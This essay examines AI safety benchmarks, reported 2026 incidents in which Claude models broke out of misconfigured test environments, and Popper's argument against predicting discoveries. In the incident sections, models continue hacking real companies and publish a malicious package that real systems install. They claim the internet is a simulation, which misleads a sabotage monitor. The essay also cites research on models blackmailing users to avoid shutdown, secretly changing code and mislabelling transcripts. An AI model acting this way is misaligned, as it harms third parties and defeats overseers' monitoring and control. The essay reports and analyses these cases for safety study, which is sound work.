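Yu and colleagues searched the literature on AI safety benchmarks and classified 210 benchmarks by hand. They recorded which dangers each one covers, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and what connects its score to real-world harm. They used the table of knowns and unknowns to classify coverage.

| Category | Benchmarks | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | Fixed prompts for a listed danger, such as biased or toxic replies |
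| Known unknowns | 33 | Automated searches for new ways to trigger a listed danger |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | Documented problems that safety tests usually omit, such as distribution shift |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | Exploration that can reveal behaviour nobody predicted |

The paper describes these counts as indicative, since another reader might sort some benchmarks differently. The imbalance is too large for that to matter much. Even if 20 of the known knowns belonged elsewhere, that category would still hold 150 of the 210 benchmarks.

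The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Such a score can count a rude joke the same as a usable recipe for a poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. In 143 benchmarks, the test is a single exchange with the model, so it can't show what the model would do over many hours of independent work.

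A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Their example uses an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 84.8 per cent of test prompts for sexual content. Such requests made up 5.93 per cent of a large collection of real conversations, so the estimated exposure is

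0.152 × 0.0593 = 0.0090, or about nine in every 1,000 queries.

For violence and extremism the refusal rate was slightly lower, 80.6 per cent, but only 0.79 per cent of conversations contained such requests. The exposure is 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 1.5 in 1,000. The category with the better refusal rate therefore has six times the exposure. (The published table gives 1.2 and 11.5 in 1,000, which doesn't follow from the formula and reverses the order.)

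This correction is useful for ordinary risks, but the conversations are historical data too. If nobody in the collection made a certain request, the formula gives an exposure of zero, no matter how the model would respond to it. The review also proposes adding a safety margin to benchmark results, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry several times its expected load. If the margin multiplies the measured rate, it has the same weakness, because a rate of zero stays at zero.

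### Is a benchmark for unknown unknowns possible?

Nobody can write a test case for a danger they have not thought of. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list the unknown dangers, and the two benchmarks in their last category belong there because of how they search. One uses a language model to generate large numbers of tests, and the other lets several models interact. Researchers can then notice patterns they had not asked about, such as models copying one another's choices. Once researchers have described a pattern and written a test for it, it becomes a known danger.

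It makes sense to benchmark a method of searching for unlisted dangers. One team could hide 20 flaws in copies of a model and ask a second team, which knows nothing about them, to look for problems. If the second team finds 14, its method has a success rate of 70 per cent on flaws that the first team could imagine, but real flaws may be harder to find. Another option is to freeze a set of tests on a certain date and count how many of the failures discovered later the tests would have caught. This is like training a weather model without strong cyclones and then testing it on them, and it requires enough later failures that nobody expected.

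### The test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. A later search found a fourth, from January.

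In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew this, because they had misunderstood each other.

The models ran without their usual safeguards because the test was meant to measure what they could do. This was safe only if they could not reach any real systems, and everyone involved assumed they couldn't. The hazard therefore lay in the testers' own assumption about the test. A benchmark score could not have revealed it, because the score measured whether a model found the hidden text and did not record whose computers the model entered along the way.

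The models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real. In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 identified one target as a real company, and it continued anyway. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

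In July Anthropic took that reasoning largely at face value and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. By September it had changed its mind. In a longer assessment, it edited the evidence in the original record to make the surroundings look more real, then reran Mythos 5 from points in that record. The model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had pursued it recklessly.

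The incidents are best classed as unforeseen combinations of known hazards. Misconfigured networks are a common problem in computer security, and Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both kinds of behaviour. But it had never tested a model on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits.

Such a combination is easy to miss. The three incidents reported in July involved only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, because the circumstances that led to them were rare. When Anthropic simulated Mythos 5's situation, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs.

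The incidents also differ from one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, so the unauthorised actions that followed are evidence about the model, but not about a mistaken belief that the test was closed.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

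Undiscovered failures also make it hard to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of mid-July, treats known and unknown misalignment separately. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the developers' intentions. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It also claims that its list of routes to catastrophe is sufficient. Relying on experience with earlier models means assuming that the next model will resemble them, much as relying on a test score means assuming that new cases will resemble old ones.

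Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were reliable. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

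That doubt greatly reduces the value of a reassuring result. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods return a verdict of "low" in 90 per cent of cases where the risk really is low. If they also return "low" in 70 per cent of cases where the risk is high, the verdict reduces the reader's estimate only from 20 to 16 per cent (0.14 / 0.86). If they return "low" in 10 per cent of high-risk cases, the estimate falls below 3 per cent (0.02 / 0.74). The reader therefore needs to know how the methods perform on dangerous models to judge how much a "low" verdict should lower the estimate.

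METR's reason for agreeing will also not hold for long, because it depends on capabilities that developers are working to raise. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it requested no redactions. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

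### Open-ended exploration

One remedy is to search more widely and fix less of the outcome beforehand. There is good evidence that this finds new kinds of failure in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported that models in invented workplace scenarios would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Their updated report added four more kinds of failure, including agents that secretly changed code and agents that mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These results show that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

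Researchers still choose the scenarios, and they may all overlook the same thing. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that without a systematic classification engineers test for "failures they happen to think of". Their classification lists 15 kinds of failure, which should help a team notice gaps in its testing. But a team can work through the whole list without checking whether a supposedly offline machine is offline.

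Anthropic audited its models before release, but the audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it found in the incidents. Exploration was much more productive once it had an incident to start from. Anthropic then tested whether models would try to break out of their permitted environment during ordinary programming and data work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, so the problem was not confined to hacking exercises. The newer Mythos 5.1 made no attempts. This is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about its simulations in general because a model may behave differently when it can tell that a situation is artificial.

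### Incident reporting

The strongest evidence for incident reporting is how Anthropic found its own three incidents. It began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the records had been available for months, but nobody had searched them for such incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

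Publishing an incident also lets other developers test their models for the same behaviour. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face and ran eight of its production models through it. None carried out the attack. A version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38 per cent of runs, so this kind of training may be one cause.

Incidents can also test existing defences against failures their designers did not have in mind. The filters that Anthropic uses to stop customers from misusing Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and a filter for dangerous actions by its programming agent would have blocked two. A monitor meant to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims about a simulation misled it. When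 researchers removed those claims, the monitor flagged about half. Some defences would therefore have worked beyond the cases they were built for, which a list of known dangers could not have shown.

This approach can reveal a danger only after somebody has suffered an incident. That is acceptable for break-ins whose damage organisations can repair, but not for a catastrophe. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's July review overlooked a set of runs that contained the fourth incident. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts for others and found none of similar severity.

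### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group, watches for problems, and then widens access. Real users will try things that no tester thought of. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs independently in one conversation in a million has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in three million conversations. Staging limits how many people a failure can harm before the developer sees it.

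The calculation fails for hazards that depend on scale. If a danger arises only when millions of agents trade with one another or make the same mistake at once, a trial with a thousand users will not reveal it, however long the trial lasts. Somebody also has to recognise the failure when it happens, and the organisations in the 2026 incidents did not.

There is little direct evidence that staged release uncovers new kinds of failure. Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally, which adds a stage before public release, but this precaution has not been shown to work. The incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran before releasing models to customers. Testing a model that can act on other computers is already a kind of release, and it needs its own limits and monitoring.

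### Outside assessors with inside access

Outsiders may notice assumptions that employees no longer question, provided they can see enough. In early 2026, METR carried out a pilot assessment of the agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in narrow categories.

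The first results suggest that access changes what assessors can conclude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement was substantive, but it concerned a known danger, and the review did not identify a new one.

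The fourth incident is the best evidence that unlisted dangers can be discovered. Anthropic found the missing test runs while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing the records for an outsider exposed a gap before METR had read them. However, the January incident had already happened when METR began its pilot assessment, and it went unnoticed until August. Access reveals problems only in the records someone chooses to examine, and the pilot may not have covered those test records because it concerned agents that companies used in their own work.

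Some critics doubt that such assessors can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. This is a serious objection to relying on METR to stop a dangerous project, but a weaker one to using it as a source of information, since an assessor without legal powers can still find and publish something the company missed.

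Assessors' task matters as much as their access when the aim is to find dangers nobody has listed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and to publish as much of their evidence as possible. The history of the misconfigured tests supports this. An outside firm had built them, but it shared Anthropic's belief that the machines were offline. An assessor told only to check the company's published safety claims might also have had no reason to test that belief.

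## Can the growth of knowledge be predicted?

An assessor who checked could have found that the machines in Anthropic's misconfigured tests were online, but no assessor can check for a danger that depends on a discovery nobody has made. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that rational methods cannot predict such discoveries, and therefore cannot predict the course of history, which depends on them. If Popper was right, no dataset about the past could have included the effects of knowledge that people did not yet have.

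### Popper's argument

Popper was briefly a Marxist in 1919, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, and later became a leading critic of the idea that history follows laws from which one can forecast its next stage. He called this idea historicism. His main example was Marx's forecast that ever deeper crises would bring capitalism down. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper wrote that his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and that he could now refute it. A blog post, Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the refutation in its five steps:

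1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that would serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. The main aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

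In the same preface, Popper wrote that his argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the outcome. Social scientists can still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. For example, an economist may forecast that a rent freeze will reduce the supply of rented flats.

The premise that knowledge shapes history is hard to dispute, given how nuclear fission and antibiotics changed the twentieth century. But it is itself a generalisation about history, so Popper's refutation of historicism depends on a weak form of the view he attacked. A defender of Popper can accept this, because the argument requires only that people act on what they know, not a law about where history is heading.

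The claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge is harder to assess because it has three versions, each of which could be true without the others. The first is the logical point that nobody can already know what people will learn only later. The second is that no person or machine can work out its own future results in advance. The third is the empirical claim that people have been bad at forecasting discoveries.

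### The wheel

Popper argued that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Radical Uncertainty*, an article about the book of the same name he wrote with Mervyn King, the economist John Kay gives the invention of the wheel as an example of an event that nobody could have imagined beforehand. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had earlier used the same example in an imagined conversation. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the future, because describing it was already inventing it.

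The example of the wheel works well because the idea makes up most of the invention. For other inventions, a description is only a start. Engineers have been able to describe a fusion power station since the 1950s but still cannot build one that covers its costs. The Stone Age forecaster could also have made a useful prediction without inventing anything, such as that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

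*Radical uncertainty*, a 2016 newspaper column by Kay, offers the smartphone as a modern example. Kay wrote that if someone had described one to Milton Friedman in 1976, Friedman would not have understood, and so could not have put a sensible probability on its invention. This example is less convincing than the wheel, because Nikola Tesla predicted in a 1926 magazine interview that people would see and hear one another over any distance with a device that fitted in a vest pocket. Tesla did not know how the electronics would work, but he described the device in outline fifty years before Kay's imaginary conversation.

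Kay does not count COVID-19 as a case like the wheel. In the book, published in March 2020, he and King wrote that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. They could foresee the kind of event, but not the place, date or virus.

### Does the conclusion follow only from a definition?

The philosopher David Gordon argues in *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire) that the logical version is empty. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later but do not have now, so it is true by definition that nobody has any of it now. Gordon compares this to a professor who warns a class that they won't be able to answer some exam questions, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. That reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's definition likewise cannot show that people in the future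 will know anything we don't.

Gordon is right about the logic. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, illustrates this. For decades, most mathematicians believed that it was true and that somebody would eventually prove it. Both beliefs were correct predictions about the content of future mathematics. Popper's definition excludes them from "future knowledge" only because mathematicians already held them, or because holding them without a proof did not count as knowing.

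The objection weakens the practical conclusion less. Gordon accepts that past discoveries surprised people and says he would bet on more surprises. But this prediction generalizes from history, so its strength depends on the quality of the historical record, and it allows exceptions, which Popper wanted to rule out.

Another common reply to Popper is that people can foresee outlines without details. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Outlines are easier to get right because each added detail can only lower the chance that the whole prediction is true. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody will find a much cheaper way to store electricity within twenty years, a 70 per cent chance that, if found, it will be a battery, and a 30 per cent chance that such a battery will use sodium. The full prediction then has about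 a 20 per cent chance of being true (0.95 × 0.7 × 0.3).

A prediction in outline can be enough to act on. Expecting some new respiratory virus is reason enough to stockpile masks, though not to choose a vaccine. Telling a true outline from false ones is much harder. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, but plenty of other novels of the period described death rays. Robert Millikan, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, later thought it highly improbable that people could tap any appreciable amount of energy from atoms. A government preparing for new weapons in 1930 would have had good reason to trust Millikan over Wells.

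The outline may also require concepts that do not exist yet. Newton could not have predicted quantum mechanics even roughly, because he had no notion of a quantum. Similarly, the nineteenth-century factory owners could not have conceived of global warming. The wheel example still mostly applies to hazards of this sort.

### Predicting one's own results

Popper admitted that his short argument was not a proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published the full proof in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, in a chapter that goes from predicting theoretical knowledge to the impossibility of self-prediction. Takács traces the proof to two papers Popper published in 1950, and to the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown that any consistent formal system capable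 of basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

Part of the difficulty is timing. Suppose a computer must announce at nine o'clock the complete result it will reach at noon. If it has to go through the same steps to make the prediction, it won't finish until noon, which is too late. A shortcut might let it finish by nine, but then it would already have the result at nine and would not be predicting a later discovery. The computer must also account for how making the prediction will change its own later work.

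A version with programs makes the logic exact, using the same kind of self-reference as Gödel's theorem. Suppose a program called Oracle can correctly predict the answer of any program that answers yes or no. A second program, Contrary, runs Oracle to predict Contrary's own answer and then gives the opposite one. Oracle's prediction is therefore wrong, so no program can correctly predict every program that is able to consult it.

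This holds even in a world where the laws of physics fix everything in advance. An observer outside that world, whose forecasts never entered it, could predict it perfectly, but a forecaster inside it could not. Popper extended the point to groups. A larger computer might predict a smaller one, but the two together form a system that cannot predict itself, and the same is true of the whole community of scientists. He concluded that no society can predict its own future state of knowledge.

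The proof is sound, but it rules out only complete and infallible self-prediction, which is much less than that last sentence suggests. A computer working out the billionth digit of pi can still predict that the answer will be from 0 to 9 and will be ready by noon. A virus laboratory can predict that it will have a new pathogen's genome by Friday. Contrary defeats Oracle by acting against the forecast, which scientists seldom do. The proof also doesn't indicate how large the surprises of the next ten years will be, because Popper's theorem holds equally for a society that could foresee 99 per cent of its discoveries and one that could foresee none.

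### Hazards that depend on discoveries

Gordon's further objection is useful for sorting hazards. Even if nobody can predict every important development, somebody may be able to predict a particular one, perhaps the fall of capitalism. Popper could reply that a future discovery might rescue capitalism, but that reply works only for outcomes that a discovery could change, so the dispute has to be settled case by case.

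Probability theory makes the condition precise. Let H be a harmful event and let k stand for one possible state of future knowledge. Then

P(H) = Σ P(H | k) × P(k), summed over every possible k.

This is a weighted average, so P(H) must lie between the lowest and highest values of P(H | k), even if the forecaster knows nothing about which discoveries will come. Suppose an asteroid has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth next month. No discovery made by then will alter its path, so the forecast is 2 per cent under every k. For an impact forty years away, the chance might be 2 per cent if nobody learns to deflect an object of that size and 0.1 per cent if somebody does. This range is wider but still useful. For the release of an engineered pathogen, one discovery might raise the chance to 20 per cent and another cut it to almost nothing, and a range that wide is of little use. The forecaster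 also has to list the possible discoveries, and will omit some, as the conservationist omitted the possibility that the moth would become a pest.

The asteroid is a less secure example than it used to be. In *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, Ćirković and Walker (2021) compare two 41-year forecasts for Halley's Comet. Astronomers in 1945 could be very confident that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in February 1986. Astronomers in 2020 had better instruments and theories, but Ćirković and Walker argue that they should have been less confident about the next pass, on 28 July 2061, because by then many more countries and companies will be able to knock the comet off course. They conclude that the universe will become less predictable as deliberate action can affect more of it. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit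 around a larger one by about half an hour.

Their general conclusion is too strong, because people also use control to make things predictable. A thermostat makes a room's temperature easier to predict, and a dam makes a river's floods less erratic. Astronomers can forecast better than ever when the comet will arrive if nobody interferes, and the only doubt is about what people will do. Popper's argument never excluded conditional forecasts of this kind.

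The table applies the same test to several hazards, separating the event from the harm it causes.

| Hazard | Can new discoveries change whether it happens? | Can they change how much harm it does? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact next month | No | Hardly |
| Asteroid impact in forty years | Yes, through deflection | Yes |
| Record-breaking hurricane this season | No | A little, through better forecasts |
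| Natural pandemic | To some extent, through earlier detection in animals | Yes, through drugs and vaccines |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes, in both directions | Yes |

Records of past outbreaks help estimate how often viruses jump from animals to people, but they are poor evidence about engineered pathogens because nearly all of those outbreaks happened before anyone had the tools to engineer a pathogen.

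### Deutsch on prophecy and remedies

The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes prediction, which means drawing conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which means claiming to know what nobody can know yet. Noah's Notes, a page of reading notes, quotes his rule that no good explanation can predict an outcome, or even its probability, if new knowledge will significantly affect the outcome. One of Deutsch's examples of prophecy is the physicist Albert Michelson's 1894 claim that the most important laws of physics had all been discovered. Quantum theory and relativity followed within about ten years.

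Deutsch applies the rule to forecasts of catastrophe. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the century. Deutsch contrasts this with Russian roulette, where a player can calculate the odds because the number of chambers and bullets is fixed. The fate of civilisation depends on knowledge that people have yet to create, so on his account nobody can list the outcomes, let alone give them odds. His comparison does not settle whether a forecaster can sensibly reserve some probability for outcomes missing from the list.

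Deutsch also argues that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because people can extend today's problems into the future but cannot see solutions that nobody has thought of. He holds that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that people can therefore prevent any harm that the laws of physics allow them to prevent, if they learn how. He advises people to become better at correcting errors, since they cannot foresee them all.

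The development of COVID-19 vaccines gives some support to the view that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. A forecaster relying on that record in January 2020 would have expected no vaccine before 2024. Regulators authorised the first ones in December 2020, so assuming a four-year wait would by itself have made any estimate of deaths much too high.

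HIV is a counterexample. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said that a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later there was no licensed vaccine. Effective drug treatment arrived in the mid-1990s, after millions of people had died. Deutsch's principle does not imply that a remedy will arrive in time, and a hazard that spreads worldwide in weeks leaves little time to find one. Because remedies are unpredictable, there is equal reason to doubt confident forecasts of doom and of rescue.

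### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

The empirical claim can be tested, and mathematics provides unusually clear tests because a statement either has a proof or does not. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, put the chance at 2.3 per cent, and specialists at 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The outcome favours the specialists, who gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though they too had thought it unlikely.

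The later forecasts concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

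In November 2025, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had separate estimates for the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved and for the Riemann hypothesis. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, an earlier question by the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, covered a much shorter period. Public forecasts also came from two small play-money markets, Mantic's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*.

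| Forecast | Question | Answer given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearthis and Caracoa, late 2024 | Will AI solve a Millennium problem before July 2025? | 1 per cent | No |
| Mantic, July 2025 | When will AI solve one? | 31 per cent for 2025–2029 | 2026 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | When will the next one be solved? | September 2031; middle half of the forecast from October 2028 to February 2036 | September 2026 |
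| Metaculus, November 2025 | When will the Riemann hypothesis be settled? | December 2059 | November 2026 |
| Mantic, early 2026 | Will there be a proof of Riemann by 2028? | 25 per cent | Proof in November 2026 |

Only a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the forecast date was 33 years too late. By the following autumn it had apparently moved much closer, but it was still years off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the proof in November still came as a huge surprise, even though OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem.

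These forecasts deserve only moderate weight. Just 21 people contributed to the Riemann estimate on Metaculus, and some may not have updated their answers for months. The forecasts also depend on each question's conditions. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5 per cent chance of a date before 2030. But the question required the system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided the search, so his proof may not count.

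These forecasts are also a biased sample, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. People look them up because the events were startling, and this makes the forecasters look worse than they would over all questions. Some forecasts of AI have expected progress far too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and become world chess champion. The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true.

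Still, the errors fit the distinction between outlines and details. The market that put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2029 at 31 per cent was not badly wrong. Forecasters did much worse at predicting which problem would be solved and when. Simon and Newell also got the outline right but the date wrong.

The record probably understates the difficulty, because it contains only questions that people could write down. Bernhard Riemann, for example, stated his hypothesis 167 years before anybody proved it. In his 2016 column, Kay made the related complaint that Philip Tetlock's work on superforecasters turns an open question, such as how the Syrian war will develop, into a narrow one about the number of refugees landing in Europe. Only narrow questions can be scored. No tournament could have included a question about a discovery like the wheel, so nobody has measured a success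 rate for predicting such discoveries.

### Discoveries made by machines

The Riemann proof gives little sign that AI systems that make discoveries offer a way round Popper's argument, even though people can copy a program, inspect it and run it again. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier setting and steered the search towards one in which he might combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The only sure way to predict that suggestion was to run Claude on the problem, which would already have produced the discovery.

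Popper believed that new theories require a leap of imagination and that no method produces them automatically. In *Machine Guessing* (written and revised between 2011 and 2018), David Miller extended this to learning machines. He argued that they either guess or follow procedures that somebody has guessed will suit the task, and that logic only helps to eliminate bad guesses. The work on the Riemann proof was divided in a similar way. People and a model suggested ideas, and a proof checker called Lean rejected any step that did not follow. But a system whose guesses lead to 17 million lines of valid proof guesses very well. Miller's account is about whether a guess is justified before it is tested, so it leaves open how fast machines can find true ones.

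Developers can predict some things about their models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final training loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The loss is the model's average prediction error over a huge amount of text, and it does not indicate which theorem a model will prove. Forecasting it is most like forecasting how many champagne bottles will burst, which can be done reliably without knowing which ones will.

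AI can make discoveries more predictable when the possible answers are already listed. If chemists want to know which of a million known compounds kill a certain bacterium, they can forecast that a fast enough search will find the answer within a year, and they know it will be some subset of the million. Such a search does not make it easier to predict a new concept that isn't on any list.

Some surprises also come from secrecy. Alpöge used an unreleased model, so people inside Anthropic had evidence that forecasters on public websites lacked. A company with a stronger model than anyone else's can see some results before the rest of the world reaches them, much as a larger computer can predict a smaller one. The same discoveries may become harder for everyone else to anticipate.

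People may take a long time to understand a machine's discovery, even after it is published. Alpöge's attempt at a readable explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, observes that mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why. This is mostly a disappointment when the discovery is a theorem about primes, but if a machine found a chemical process or a flaw in widely used software, people could use it long before anyone understood its dangers.

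Faster discovery also shortens the useful life of historical data. Suppose discoveries big enough to change a certain hazard arrive at random, once every ten years on average. The chance that none has arrived since a safety test one year ago is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent, the chance falls to e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. To get back to 90 per cent, testers would have to repeat the test every five weeks, and they would need to know which discoveries to include each time.

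## Can a probability be given to a hazard nobody has thought of?

People may be able to estimate how likely it is that a future discovery will cause a disaster, even if Popper was right that nobody can describe such discoveries in advance. Governments need an estimate of this kind to decide how much to hold in reserve for emergencies they cannot name. The standard theory of rational belief makes the estimate difficult because it starts from a complete list of possibilities.

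### Why the list has to be complete

Bayesian reasoning treats a probability as a degree of belief and has a rule for changing it when evidence arrives. After learning A, a person's new probability for B should be

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Probabilities must add up to one both before and after new evidence arrives. The evidence rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones share the total. Vierø (2021) points out in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* that the range of possibilities can only shrink under this rule, whereas in practice it often grows.

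Suppose an engineer investigating a blackout gives a probability of 0.6 to an equipment fault, 0.3 to storm damage and 0.1 to operator error. The engineer has not thought of a cyberattack on the grid, so an attack implicitly has a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because the probability of an attack occurring together with any evidence is also zero. If tests then rule out all three listed causes, the engineer has observed a result that had a probability of zero, and the formula for conditional probability requires dividing by zero.

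Svetlova and van Elst trace this limitation to the theory of choice that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage's theory assumes that a person knows every possible state of the world and is unsure only which one is real, so it doesn't cover someone who doubts that they have thought of everything.

### Adding a possibility

A colleague now mentions the possibility of an attack, and the engineer gives it a probability of 0.2. The probabilities of the other causes must then fall by a total of 0.2. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the old probabilities all shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Here, each is multiplied by 0.8.

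| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Storm damage | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Operator error | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Deliberate attack | not on the list | 0.20 |
| Another blackout within a year | 0.10 | 0.20 |

This is sensible for the three original causes, since hearing about attacks is no reason to favour faults over storms. But the rule determines only the ratios between their probabilities, so the 0.2 came from the engineer's own judgment.

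The last row shows a more serious problem. The engineer had thought there was a 10 per cent chance of another blackout within a year, whichever of the three causes was to blame. Attackers tend to try again, so suppose the chance after an attack is 60 per cent. The overall chance of another blackout is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, which changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:4. The engineer's reasoning is sound, but it breaks the rule if the rule is meant to cover every pair of incompatible statements.

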